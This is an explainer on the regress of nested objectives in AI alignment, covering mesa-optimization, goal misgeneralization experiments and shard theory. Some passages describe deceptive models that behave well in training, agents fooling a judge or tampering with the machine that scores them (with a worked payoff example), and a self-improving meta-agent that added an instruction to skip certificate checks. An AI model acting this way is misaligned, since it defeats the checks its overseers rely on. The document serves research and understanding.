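# Shard theory and the regress of nested objectives

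## What is the regress of nested objectives?

The regress of nested objectives is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Engineers train most modern AI systems with an automatic procedure that adjusts a neural network until its outputs score well on some measure. If the trained network runs its own search, using its own criterion, then there are two objectives, the one that guided training and the one that guides the network. The network might then produce another searcher with a third objective. Trusting the whole system therefore seems to require an objective for every level and a check of each against the level above, with no obvious place to stop.

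Shard theory describes a trained agent's values as many influences that past reinforcement built up, each active in certain contexts. If that description is right, there may be no single objective to name. Whether this would remove the regress depends on which difficulty is meant, because the word "regress" covers more than one.

### How training adjusts a network

A neural network is a calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together go by the symbol θ. Gradient descent changes them in small steps. The training program runs the network on some examples and computes a loss L, a number for how bad the outputs were. It works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every parameter a little in the helpful direction:

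$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here η sets the size of the step. After very many steps the outputs are usually good.

Reinforcement learning uses the same machinery where nobody can supply the right answer, only a reward for what happened. The network's rule for turning what it observes into actions is its policy, π. The agent acts, rewards arrive, and the program shifts the parameters so that actions which turned out better than expected become more probable in similar situations. In a simple version the step is

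$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, A \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where s is the observation, a the action, and A the amount by which the result beat expectations. Many systems estimate the expected result with a second component, the critic, and engineers then call the policy the actor.

Both rules change numbers in the network so that its outputs score better on the training examples, without specifying a goal for the network. Any internal arrangement that produces the same outputs scores equally well.

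### Base objective and mesa-objective

The vocabulary of the debate comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an explicitly represented objective function. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal algorithm. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer because the person who designed it did the searching.

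Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through settings of the parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call its criterion (low loss, or high expected reward) the base objective. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer, after a Greek word that they gloss as "below", and the criterion of its search is the mesa-objective. Inner alignment is the match between these two objectives, while outer alignment is the match between the base objective and what the programmers wanted. Training may instead produce a bundle of rules of thumb with no search in it, in which case the network has no mesa-objective. Some conditions, such as very varied tasks, might favour inner search.

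Why should the two objectives ever differ? *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* gives the relation in two lines, on the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy by its own lights:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \, \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)]$$

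Training picks parameters by how well the resulting policy scores, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour on the training data score equally well. For example, if pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on, an agent that maximizes lamplight will behave identically to one that maximizes button presses. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that this problem can arise wherever gradient descent trains a flexible model, which includes next-word prediction as well as reinforcement learning.

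The base objective ranks whole networks, while the mesa-objective ranks the actions or plans that a network considers. The two therefore match when the policy that does best by the mesa-objective also does well by the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this robust alignment if it holds in new situations too, and pseudo-alignment if it holds only on past training data.

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where a coin, the only source of reward, always lay against the wall at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they ran to the far end and generally ignored the coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels,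 while a baseline that cycled at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels improved the results greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

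The experiment doesn't show that the agent's mesa-objective was "go right". A network that had only learned to press right unless there is lava ahead would act much the same without doing any search, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The coin experiments concern the agent's behavioral objective, a separate term that Hubinger and colleagues use for whatever a system's behavior appears to optimize.

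### From one inner objective to many

The argument for a gap applies to any process that selects searchers by their results on a limited sample of cases, not just gradient descent. The regress arises because a mesa-optimizer that finds tools, sub-programs or successors by trying them out is also such a process, so what it finds may have a different objective again.

Hubinger, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, had already noticed the second level. A model may learn to do some learning of its own while it runs. Even if the model's objective matches the loss function, the policy it learns may not be safe. Hubinger describes the problem as "forwarding" the guarantee from the training process to the learning process inside the model. Leike, in *What is inner alignment?*, gives a concrete setup in which an outer policy trains on a stream of small decision problems that return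 observations but no reward. The outer policy has to work out from the observations what counts as success in each problem, so it may implicitly learn a reward function that nobody wrote.

Barnett's *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* numbers the levels. Level 0 is the match between human values and the base objective, Level 1 the match between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and Level 2 the match between the mesa-objective and the objective of an optimizer that the mesa-optimizer creates. In Barnett's maze example, the designers want an agent that reaches the exit, but during training the exit is always at position (10, 10), so the agent learns to search for routes to (10, 10). While running, it creates another search to find short routes, and this second search maximizes distance from the origin. In a ten-by-ten maze, all three objectives lead to the same position. Barnett's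 other main example starts with natural selection, which produced humans who care more about food and happiness than about offspring. A human who wants to get rich builds an AI to run a paperclip factory, and the AI's own training may also go wrong, which adds a Level 3.

Barnett thought some links in such a chain were more likely than others. An incompetent mesa-optimizer cannot build another optimizer, and a very competent one would build only optimizers that share its objective. The danger comes from a mesa-optimizer that is competent enough to build another optimizer but not to control it. Barnett also doubted that a network would build a second optimizer out of its own weights, but thought this would be more likely once people gave networks lasting resources, such as the ability to write and run programs.

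People have since built systems that revise their own prompts, tools and workflows, and sometimes the procedure by which they make revisions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys these systems and describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on one with a "meta-agent" that rewrites both a working agent and its own improvement procedure. The experimenters planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates, and the meta-agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on new, harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. A fault at one level passed to the next and persisted, which is the part of Barnett's picture that matters most in practice.

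Barnett compares the chain to a game of telephone, in which the objective grows less correlated with the base objective at every level. That may be a fair expectation, but nothing guarantees it. For example, in a twenty-by-twenty maze with the exit at (18, 19), the maze agent's Level 1 objective leads to (10, 10), about twelve squares from the exit in a straight line. The Level 2 objective leads to the far corner at (20, 20), which is only about two squares from the exit, so the second error undoes most of the first.

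The post advised avoiding mesa-optimizers altogether, advice that Barnett withdrew. In a note added in 2023, he calls the post "pretty confused and confusing" and remarks that avoiding mesa-optimizers now sounds like never building powerful AI. He also observes that the post comes close to the problem of robust delegation, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe in *Embedded Agency* as the problem of building a successor that one can trust. They distinguish it from subsystem alignment, the problem of stopping the parts of one agent from working at cross purposes. Barnett's maze is an example of subsystem alignment, and the paperclip factory is an example of robust delegation. Inside one network, the regress has to end, because the network has limited computation to divide among nested searches and, as Demski and Garrabrant note, an inner search is worth having only if it makes the problem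 smaller. Computation doesn't limit the regress in the same way across a line of successors, since each can have more than the last.

*It Can't Be Mesa-Optimizers All The Way Down*, by an undergraduate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, makes an opposing argument. It starts from two common beliefs, that optimizers can spawn other optimizers with rival objectives, and that sufficiently strong optimizers become coherent, meaning that they come to pursue one consistent set of preferences. Suppose a strong optimizer spawns a rival. If the rival loses, the original objective survives and the chain is harmless. If the rival wins, it is an optimizer too, so it can spawn a rival of its own and face the same two outcomes. The two beliefs therefore cannot both hold without limit, because either the chain reaches an optimizer that always prevails over its offspring, or no optimizer is ever secure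 and lasting coherence is impossible.

The argument is logically sound enough, and formal work bears on where the chain might end. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) asks when a rational agent that can rewrite itself will leave its goals intact. It finds that the ability is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of the rewriting and judges the future by its current utility function. So the chain can end in theory, with an agent that seems to resemble Barnett's very competent optimizer. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes the assumption of perfect rationality. It finds that self-modification causes no further drift in an agent with slightly wrong values, an inaccurate model of the world or the wrong discount rate. But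 if an agent sometimes fails to pick the best action, modifying itself can make it more misaligned, and the misalignment may grow exponentially. Real systems do sometimes fail in this way, so Barnett's middling range may be wide.

Even where the chain ends, the argument is less reassuring than its title suggests. It shows that some objective must eventually persist if coherence is to last, but not that this will be the base objective, which may have been lost at Level 1, leaving a stable line of successors that pursue something else. The post's author raises a related doubt, that an optimizer able to beat every rival it spawns would already have solved alignment for itself, in which case the argument only restates the problem.

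### What three handovers preserve

To put numbers on the telephone image, suppose that each handover from one level to the next preserves the objective with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Three handovers then preserve it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. After seven, the probability is below one half. To keep a 0.9 chance over three handovers, each would have to succeed with probability of about 0.966.

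The result depends heavily on the assumption that handovers fail independently. Without that assumption, a success rate of 0.9 at each of three handovers implies only that the overall rate is between 0.7 and 0.9. It is 0.9 if a shared flaw makes the same tenth of cases fail every time, and 0.7 if each handover fails on a different tenth. Over ten handovers, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, compared with 0.35 if failures are independent.

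One should expect shared flaws. Langosco and colleagues came close to measuring a double handover when they examined the critic and the actor of their coin agent separately. The critic put a high value on the end of the level, and the presence of the coin did not discernibly change its estimate. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, yet the actor carried on through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned "reach the wall" instead of "reach the coin", and the actor had learned "move right" instead of "reach the wall". Langosco and colleagues call this a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Neither component is known to be an optimizer in Hubinger's sense, so this is an analogy for the regress, not an instance of it. Still, both errors plausibly have the same cause, which is that the coin, the wall and the right-hand edge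 always went together in the training levels.

The rate need not stay constant either. If competence at passing on objectives improves down the chain, the three probabilities might be 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and their product is 0.89, only slightly below the first alone. If Tětek and colleagues' imperfect chooser is the better model, the probabilities fall along the chain instead.

Hubinger notes that a deceptive model, one that behaves well in training for ulterior reasons, could deliberately run its own search in a way that favours models aligned with itself. If an earlier handover has produced such a model, every later one might perfectly preserve the wrong objective. The calculation also assumes that each level has one objective, which either survives or doesn't, and shard theory disputes this assumption.

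### Attribution, explanation and assurance

"The regress" may refer to any of three questions: which objective each level has (attribution), whether citing an inner agent explains the outer one (explanation), and whether safety requires a check at every level (assurance). One can solve such a question by answering it, or dissolve it by showing that it rests on a mistake and so needs no answer.

Attribution can be solved if researchers can find the search inside the network and identify the criterion it scores by. The problem disappears at any level that has no such criterion. Showing that a level has none requires evidence from inside the system, because an observer can always fit some objective to behaviour, even if it is just "1 for doing whatever the system in fact does, and 0 otherwise". It must also account for behaviour that looks purposeful. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues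 compared how probable a path would be for a goal-seeking agent and for an arbitrary policy. They classified a policy that reliably walked to the wrong square as an agent with probability 0.9999, without examining its internals.

Objectives can also be too easy to find. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary networks and their training procedures as nested optimization problems, each with its own internal objective. On this account, even gradient descent with momentum has two levels. Many of these objectives amount to compressing data well, and nobody worries about them. Alignment is concerned with a narrower case, in which a search steers events in the world by a criterion nobody chose.

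The regress of explanation is the easiest of the three to deal with. Suppose someone says that the coin agent runs right because something inside it wants to go right. That inner want also needs an explanation, and adding a smaller agent inside the first doesn't provide one. Philosophers call this the homunculus fallacy. We can solve the problem by breaking the process into steps that require no understanding, such as generating candidates, scoring them and keeping the best. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, "intelligence must be built up of non-intelligent parts". We could also dissolve the problem by showing that the account never relied on an inner agent. This is easy for the 2019 definitions, because Hubinger and colleagues explicitly warn that a mesa-optimizer is a network running a certain kind of algorithm, not a subagent inside the network.

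Assurance is harder. One could solve it level by level, or by something like mathematical induction. A commenter on Barnett's post proposed that alignment be "hereditary", meaning that a model should have a technique for aligning any optimizer it creates and should teach its creation the same technique. Verifying the first level, and that each model passes the technique on, would then be enough to cover every later level. Barnett replied that a model with the right objective might still fail to pass the technique on correctly, most likely midway through training, so the inductive step has to cover competence as well as aims.

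Resolving the regress would take a proof that no further level will arise, or that a check at one level covers all those beneath it. Neither proof is available. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* says that researchers have little idea when mesa-optimizers can arise and lack the formal tools to find out. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a program that should only ever print 1, and an inspector who cannot read its code and can only watch it run. To be sure of a random program of a given length, the inspector would have to watch for a number of steps that grows with the length faster than any computable function. This is a worst case, and trained networks are not random programs, but it rules out observation alone as a general method.

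Assurance can also fail when the question of attributing an objective never arises. In Roesner and Kohno's certificate experiment, the fault reached the meta-agent's successors without anyone establishing what the meta-agent's objective was, or whether it had one. Pu and colleagues accordingly ask for fresh evaluation whenever the improvement mechanism changes, regardless of the system's internals. A theory in which no level has an identifiable objective would remove the problem of attribution, but all of those checks might still be needed.

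## What does shard theory say a trained agent's values are?

Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, proposed shard theory in September 2022. Their essay *The shard theory of human values* is mainly about people. They call each of the learned, context-bound influences that they think make up a person's values a "shard". CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates the person's reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Those thoughts come more readily next time, and after enough smiles the person has a friendship shard.

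"Shard" is a broader word than "value". Few people would list donuts among their values, but many have something in their heads that steers them towards a donut when one is within reach. According to *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, an independent summary of the theory, Pope and Turner would call that a donut shard.

### From a reflex to a plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby whose brain is genetically wired to release reward when it tastes sugar. At first the baby doesn't know what juice is. If it happens to grab a juice pouch in front of it and some juice reaches its mouth, the taste triggers reward, and its brain strengthens the computations that just produced the movement. This step is called credit assignment. After a few repetitions, the baby reflexively reaches for a pouch when one is in the middle of its visual field.

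Meanwhile, the baby is learning to predict what it will see, hear and feel next. This learning needs no reward, because what happens next shows whether the prediction was right. It gradually produces a world model, a learned representation of how the baby's surroundings work, in which a pouch still exists when the baby looks away. The juice reflex can now respond to a pouch in the model as well as one the baby sees. If the model places a pouch behind the baby, the baby can turn around and get the juice, and the reward strengthens the turning too.

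At first the baby plans crudely, using the model to predict the result of a short series of movements, such as crawling round a chair and then reaching. If the predicted result includes juice, the computations that used to set off a grab now make the baby more likely to carry out the series. The baby doesn't have to compare many plans or find the best one.

By now other rewards have built other shards, such as one for being near people or one for playing with toys. Several can activate at once, but the baby can carry out only one plan at a time. Pope and Turner call the process of settling on a plan bidding. The juice shard bids for a plan when it activates in a way that, in the past, would have made the baby more likely to carry out juice-getting plans. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who condensed the theory into nine theses, suggests that a bid might consist of bringing a memory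 of drinking juice to mind at the right moment. Reinforcement would build that habit only if recalling the memory had led to juice before.

The 2024 essay *Shard Theory*, which checks Chan's theses against psychology and neuroscience, finds no obvious way for the reward system to control whether a person is conscious of something. But it describes an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which people searched for circles of a given colour and earned money for finding some colours. They became faster at finding those colours, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine. So past reward can at least change what people notice, and that may be enough for a bid.

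### Why the shard favours juice and not reward

Reward arrives after the baby has acted, and it can only strengthen computations that were already running, which dealt with pouches, hands and chairs. The baby had no concept of its own reward circuitry, so credit assignment had no thought like "this will bring reward" to strengthen. By the time a person learns that brains have reward systems, the older shards are well established. They respond to whether the world model predicts that a plan will lead to juice or friends, and directly stimulating the reward circuitry leads to neither.

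The shard account can accommodate a famous experiment that might seem to contradict it. *Shard Theory* recounts how the psychologist Milner put an electrode in the wrong part of a rat's brain and found that rats would press a lever to stimulate that area until they were exhausted, ignoring food even when starving. On the shard account, the reward strengthened the habit of pressing the lever because pressing came just before it. But the account predicts that an agent that foresaw this effect before ever touching the lever would keep away, much as people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts.

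Turner's test for whether an agent cares about reward itself is to offer it reward without the task, or the task without reward. He guesses that most people would prefer the pleasure of pizza without the pizza to the pizza without the pleasure, though he doubts that pleasure and reward are the same thing in the brain. He has also given up part of the argument in the case of language models, because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward are already there to be strengthened. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes how an agent could come to think about reward without reading about it. An agent with a strong exploration bonus, a training incentive to try new things, might work out that it has a reward register and become curious about setting it. The paper finds each step of this story reasonable, though there are eight of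 them.

### One update worked by hand

The claim that reward strengthens whatever came before it has an exact counterpart in the reinforcement-learning step given earlier, which researchers call a policy-gradient rule. Its simplest form, REINFORCE, uses the plain reward r in place of the amount by which the result beat expectations:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

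In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) study the rule in about the smallest setting that has contexts, and a version of that setting is easy to work through by hand.

Let the baby have two options, to reach or not to reach, and two contexts, the kitchen and the garden. Each context has its own weight w, and the probability of reaching is σ(w) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is 0.50 when w is 0. Both weights start at 0. The baby reaches in the kitchen and gets a reward of 1, with a learning rate (η) of 1. The slope of log σ(w) is 1 − σ(w), so

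$$\Delta w_{\text{kitchen}} = 1 \times 1 \times (1 - 0.50) = 0.50, \qquad \sigma(0.50) \approx 0.62$$

The probability of reaching in the kitchen has risen from 0.50 to 0.62. In the garden it is still 0.50, because the garden weight did not affect the action and so its gradient is zero. A second reward in the kitchen adds 0.38 to the kitchen weight and raises the probability there to 0.71. The kitchen weight now meets the full definition of a shard, which is a contextual influence on decisions that exists because of past reinforcement.

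The reward sets the size of the step, but the policy doesn't take it as an input or keep a record of it. If the reward were zero from then on, this rule would make no further changes, and the baby would go on reaching in the kitchen with probability 0.71. This is peculiar to the simplest rule. If the step depends on whether the result beat expectations, a missing reward falls short of them and the habit fades.

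Real networks don't keep a separate weight for every context. Suppose the kitchen and the garden have something in common, such as a pouch in view, and a shared weight b responds to it, so that the probability of reaching is σ(w + b) in each place. With everything starting at 0, one reward in the kitchen now raises both the kitchen weight and b by 0.50. The probability of reaching becomes σ(1.0), or 0.73, in the kitchen and σ(0.5), or 0.62, in the garden, where the baby has never had any juice. More generally, if x(s) is the list of features that the agent registers in context s, and the probability depends on a weighted sum of them, then a reward in s changes the sum in another context s′ by

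$$\eta \, r \, (1 - \pi) \; x(s) \cdot x(s')$$

where π is the probability, before the update, of the action that the agent took. The habit spreads in proportion to the overlap in features. In a deep network the features are learned as well, so what counts as a similar context depends on how the network represents it and may surprise an observer.

Sharing can also be harmful. Suppose the pouches in the garden contain soap for blowing bubbles, so the right choice there is not to reach. The same kitchen reward then lowers the probability of the right choice in the garden from 0.50 to 0.38. Schaul and colleagues analyse this kind of conflict and find that the context where the agent happens to do better tends to dominate, because it yields more reward to learn from. Progress in the other context stalls or reverses until the agent has nearly mastered the first. If shards form by a rule like this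 one, some probably form one at a time while hindering one another, and the order of an agent's experiences could matter a good deal.

The calculation shows how an agent can acquire a habit without representing reward, but not that the habit will be about juice. A reward in the kitchen strengthens every feature that was present and helped to produce the action, including the colour of the pouch and the sound of a parent's voice. The coin agents in Langosco and colleagues' experiments also learned from policy gradients, and they ended up running to the wall. An agent's shards will favour something that accompanied reward in training, which may not be what the designers intended.

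### Neither one agent nor a committee

Chan compares the shard picture with three other models of an agent. A rational agent has a single ranking of possible worlds and can search well enough to find a plan that leads to a high-ranking one. Given a choice between a bottle of juice and an interesting adult, it would work out which was worth more and go there. The baby in the example may set off towards the adult, turn when it sees the bottle, and then turn back, because each change of view activates a different shard. A rational agent may change its mind too, when it learns something new, but the shard picture also predicts dithering that doesn't benefit the baby.

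Subagent models also divide the agent into parts, but they treat each part as a fairly rational agent with its own utility function. This would help little with the regress, since each of these agents would have its own objective. Pope and Turner think that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. Shards don't have their own world models, and by default they don't do their own planning, although the theory also allows for agentic shards, which pursue a goal strategically across many contexts. The two views differ partly in emphasis. A proponent of subagent models told Chan that these models can also include parts that are dormant most of the time or merely carry out habits, and Chan agreed.

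Chan's last comparison is with the work of Steven Byrnes, who models the human brain as a large subsystem that learns from scratch and a much smaller one that steers it. Turner says that shard theory owes an enormous amount to this model. Chan wrote that Byrnes's model has built-in social instincts and complex drives such as disgust, whereas shard theory assumes only built-in rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions. Byrnes replied that he more or less accepts the second description, and Chan conceded that the contrast was imprecise.

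In a later interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on alignment research, Pope shifted part of the role of values from choosing between plans to thinking of them. He said that some of people's values affect which plans come to mind. For example, someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. Other values rank the plans a person has thought of. Only the ranking resembles a mesa-objective. A bias in which plans come to mind could affect behaviour just as much, but someone who inspected the agent only for a scoring rule would miss it.

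The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that people also tend to think of things they have done before or would find easy, and that this tendency hardly counts as a value. Pope answered that values differ from such tendencies mostly in that people endorse them, in themselves and in each other. A programmer who is better at Python than JavaScript would happily take a pill that reversed this, but most people want to go on being good people. On this view, whether an influence counts as a value depends partly on other influences in the same mind and partly on whether other people endorse it.

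### The brain behind the theory

The human version of the theory assumes that most of the brain's circuits start out roughly random and learn their functions during life, that the brain trains itself to predict its own sensory input, and that it does reinforcement learning using reward circuitry that the genes specify. In the interview, Pope compared the last two processes to the training of language models, which learn mostly by predicting text and then get a little reinforcement learning. He allowed that the genome specifies how the cortex is structured at birth, and even some exact behavioural circuits, but he thinks the cortex's starting structure contains little information about behaviour.

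Pope and Turner support the first assumption by arguing that the genome can't wire a fear of death directly to the concept of death, because each person learns that concept and stores it in a different set of neurons. Byrnes, who makes a similar argument, imagines a genome with instructions to connect neurons 89,642 and 976,387 of the temporal lobe to the brain's fear circuits. It would be an odd coincidence if those neurons represented death in everyone.

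The main challenge came from the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, whose *The heritability of human values* (2022) calls shard theory a relatively "Blank Slate" account and contrasts it with a century and a half of behaviour genetics. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation across a population that is due to genetic differences. A review of twin studies covering 17,804 traits found an average heritability of 49 per cent and usually negligible effects from the family in which people grew up. Political values are about 40 per cent heritable, and Miller cites similar evidence for moral and religious values and for tastes in food. He also argues that heritability should fall with age if genes only set up some reward circuits before birth and experience does the rest, but it often rises. The heritability of intelligence, for example, rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to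 about 80 per cent in adulthood. Miller thinks the argument about addresses would also rule out hearts and retinas, which the genome builds without having to inspect a finished one.

Pope replied that he would have guessed that genes explain about half the variation in values. Shard theory describes how genes influence values and doesn't predict a particular level of heritability. Genes can vary the reward circuitry, which keeps shaping values throughout life. Similarly, an artificial agent starts out acting at random, and its behavior reflects its reward function more and more as training proceeds. Byrnes gave the example of Alice, whose genes would make her sympathetic to authoritarian ideas, but who never hears any during her sheltered childhood. When she encounters them as an adult, they appeal to her. If many people are like Alice, heritability will rise with age even though nobody inherits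 a political opinion. Byrnes also pointed out that only the fine wiring of the cortex needs to be random. Engineers likewise fix the layout of an image-recognition network before training, and the network still has to learn to recognize everything.

This seems an adequate answer to the heritability figures. But it means the figures can't count in favour of the theory either, since Pope thinks the theory rules out only extreme genetic determinism. The answer also makes the theory depend more on the inborn reward circuitry, which Pope and Turner call "crude", though Byrnes wouldn't. He guesses that describing the circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. Miller's remaining complaint is that the theory makes no use of what evolution designed our preferences to do, and nobody in the exchange really answered it.

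*Shard Theory* accepts that much of human learning is contextual, but notes that conditioning, which the juice story describes, is only one of several kinds of learning. People pick up most of the ideas behind their long-term plans by imitation or from what others tell them. Conscious thought can also connect experiences from different contexts and override a habit, as when someone on a diet reaches for the juice and then takes water. The essay presents this as an occasional interruption, not as the normal way people run their lives.

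Chan points out that artificial agents could have shards even if people don't, but adds that the theory would still lose credibility if it were wrong about people, since Pope and Turner derived it from the human example.

### What counts as one shard?

Chan knows of no procedure for listing a trained network's shards, even given a complete description of the network, and no very precise definition of a shard from which to build one. He also notes that the theory doesn't specify what form the shards' bids take, how much weight each shard has, or how the planner combines the bids.

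*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* suggests grouping into one shard all the computations that once steered the agent towards the same kind of rewarding event. An agent rewarded for picking things up would have one shard containing every computation that used to lead to picking something up, even if some no longer do. For example, someone whose liking for the sight of apples once led them to real apples may later develop a taste for art and buy paintings of apples. The author accepts this as a description of what reinforcement learning produces, but finds it very broad for agents trained purely by policy gradients and has trouble deriving non-obvious, falsifiable predictions from it.

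In the kitchen and garden example, there are clearly two influences when the weights are separate. Once there is a shared weight, a single reward in the kitchen produces a habit in both places, and the number of shards becomes unclear. One could count one shard, because the same reward produced all of it, two overlapping shards, because there are two contexts, or three, because there are three weights. The definition doesn't determine which count is correct, and in a large network almost every weight is shared.

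Anthis (2022), in *Unpacking Shard Theory as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight*, goes further and doubts that the theory needs the concept of a shard. He thinks that replacing "shard" with "value" throughout the main essay would lose very little, and he notes that two of the related essays never use the word. Turner replied that calling the present version a theory may have been a mistake and that it wasn't yet at the stage of precise predictions. He did offer an informal prediction about an agent trained on mazes in which it starts on the left and the exit is red and always somewhere on the right. He expects that the agent won't simply search for the exit in every situation. It may have one component that favours moving right and another that favours going to red things, so that in a new maze it heads for a red square if it can see one and otherwise goes right, competently in both cases.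 Behaviour alone couldn't confirm that the agent has two such components, because an agent with a single objective that ranked red squares first and rightward progress second would take the same routes.

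## How would shard theory remove the need for an objective at each level?

Nobody has made a single, unified argument that shard theory removes the regress. Most of the case appears in Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), an essay against dividing alignment into an outer and an inner problem. The rest comes from Pope and from Charles Foster, a commenter whom Turner quotes. Their points amount to four arguments, about what reward does, what sort of thing a value is, where one agent ends and another begins, and how to explain a decision. A reader can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest, and each has different implications for attribution, explanation and assurance.

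### The plan that Turner rejects

Turner criticizes a two-step strategy that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described in an interview with AXRP. The first step is to find an objective that captures what people want. The second is to build a system that adopts that objective and optimizes for nothing else. The regress assumes that something like the second step has to succeed at every level. Christiano himself noticed that the plan uses "objective" in two senses, first as a score for systems or their behaviour and then as something for a system to want.

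Turner objects to both steps. The first requires what he calls robust grading, a measure that still gives the right answer when a very capable agent is trying to maximize it. Suppose an agent cares about how many diamonds a clever judge expects from each of its plans, and not about the diamonds themselves. It then has a reason to look for plans that fool the judge. Turner is 95 per cent confident that any such measure can be fooled, because there are so many possible plans and real-world tasks are so hard to define exactly.

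An agent can also raise its score on a measure that runs on a physical machine by altering the machine. A penalty for tampering doesn't remove the incentive if the agent expects to run long enough to make up the loss. Suppose honest work scores 1 point per step, while tampering loses 100 points once and then scores 10 points per step. An agent that adds up its score does better by tampering if it expects at least twelve more steps.

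Turner thinks the second step is unnecessary because an agent could simply care about diamonds, and then nobody would need a measure that is safe to maximize. He and Hubinger disagree less here than it seems. Turner describes an imagined exchange between them, which Hubinger accepted as a reasonable account of the other side's views. In it, a trainer watches an AI through one-way glass and rewards it for reaching gold coins. The AI could fool the trainer with a convincing video display while it touched a silver coin. Turner says this doesn't matter if training has produced an AI that cares only about gold coins. The imagined Hubinger replies that this is technically true, but that in practice the trainer will need more rewards to rule out silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception.

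### Reward as a chisel

In place of the two-step plan, Turner compares reward to a chisel. Reward shapes a network's computations, but it doesn't have to resemble the intended result, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. Someone who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. Raised paws aren't the trainer's goal, but the treat strengthens a movement that later training can build on.

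Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes the same point more formally. A utility function gives the relative goodness of outcomes. In the policy-gradient rule, reward is only a multiplier on a change to the weights. The one-weight agent in the kitchen shows the difference. It starts out equally likely to reach or not to reach, and the learning rate is 1. Here are three reward schemes, each of which makes reaching worth exactly 1 point more than not reaching:

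| Reward for reaching | Reward for not reaching | Probability of reaching next time, if it reached | Probability of reaching next time, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

The three schemes rank the outcomes identically, but they shape the agent quite differently. Under the last scheme, an agent that happens to hold back becomes less likely to reach in future, even though reaching earns more reward.

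The example also shows why treating reward as a goal can work in practice. Averaged over the agent's two possible actions, the weight rises by 0.25 under every scheme, so over many trials the agent does tend to favor the higher-ranked action. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, whom Turner quotes, compares the view that training optimizes a network for reward to Newtonian mechanics and the chisel view to quantum mechanics. The chisel view describes training more accurately but is harder to reason with.

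Turner argues that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies it, as with the lamp and the button. This is a reply to the objection that training should favour agents that want reward, because it keeps whatever earns reward. Pope gives a real example, the language model GPT-3, which was trained purely to reduce its errors in predicting text. A user can easily prompt it to pick out examples it will find hard for its own further training, which a system that wanted low prediction error wouldn't do.

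If this is right, the training process has no goal to pass down, so it's misleading to picture an objective becoming garbled on the way, as in Barnett's game of telephone. The trained network could still have an objective of its own, because reward that only shapes a network can produce a network that runs a search. Hubinger and colleagues' argument doesn't require the network to receive reward as a goal, since their base objective only ranks networks.

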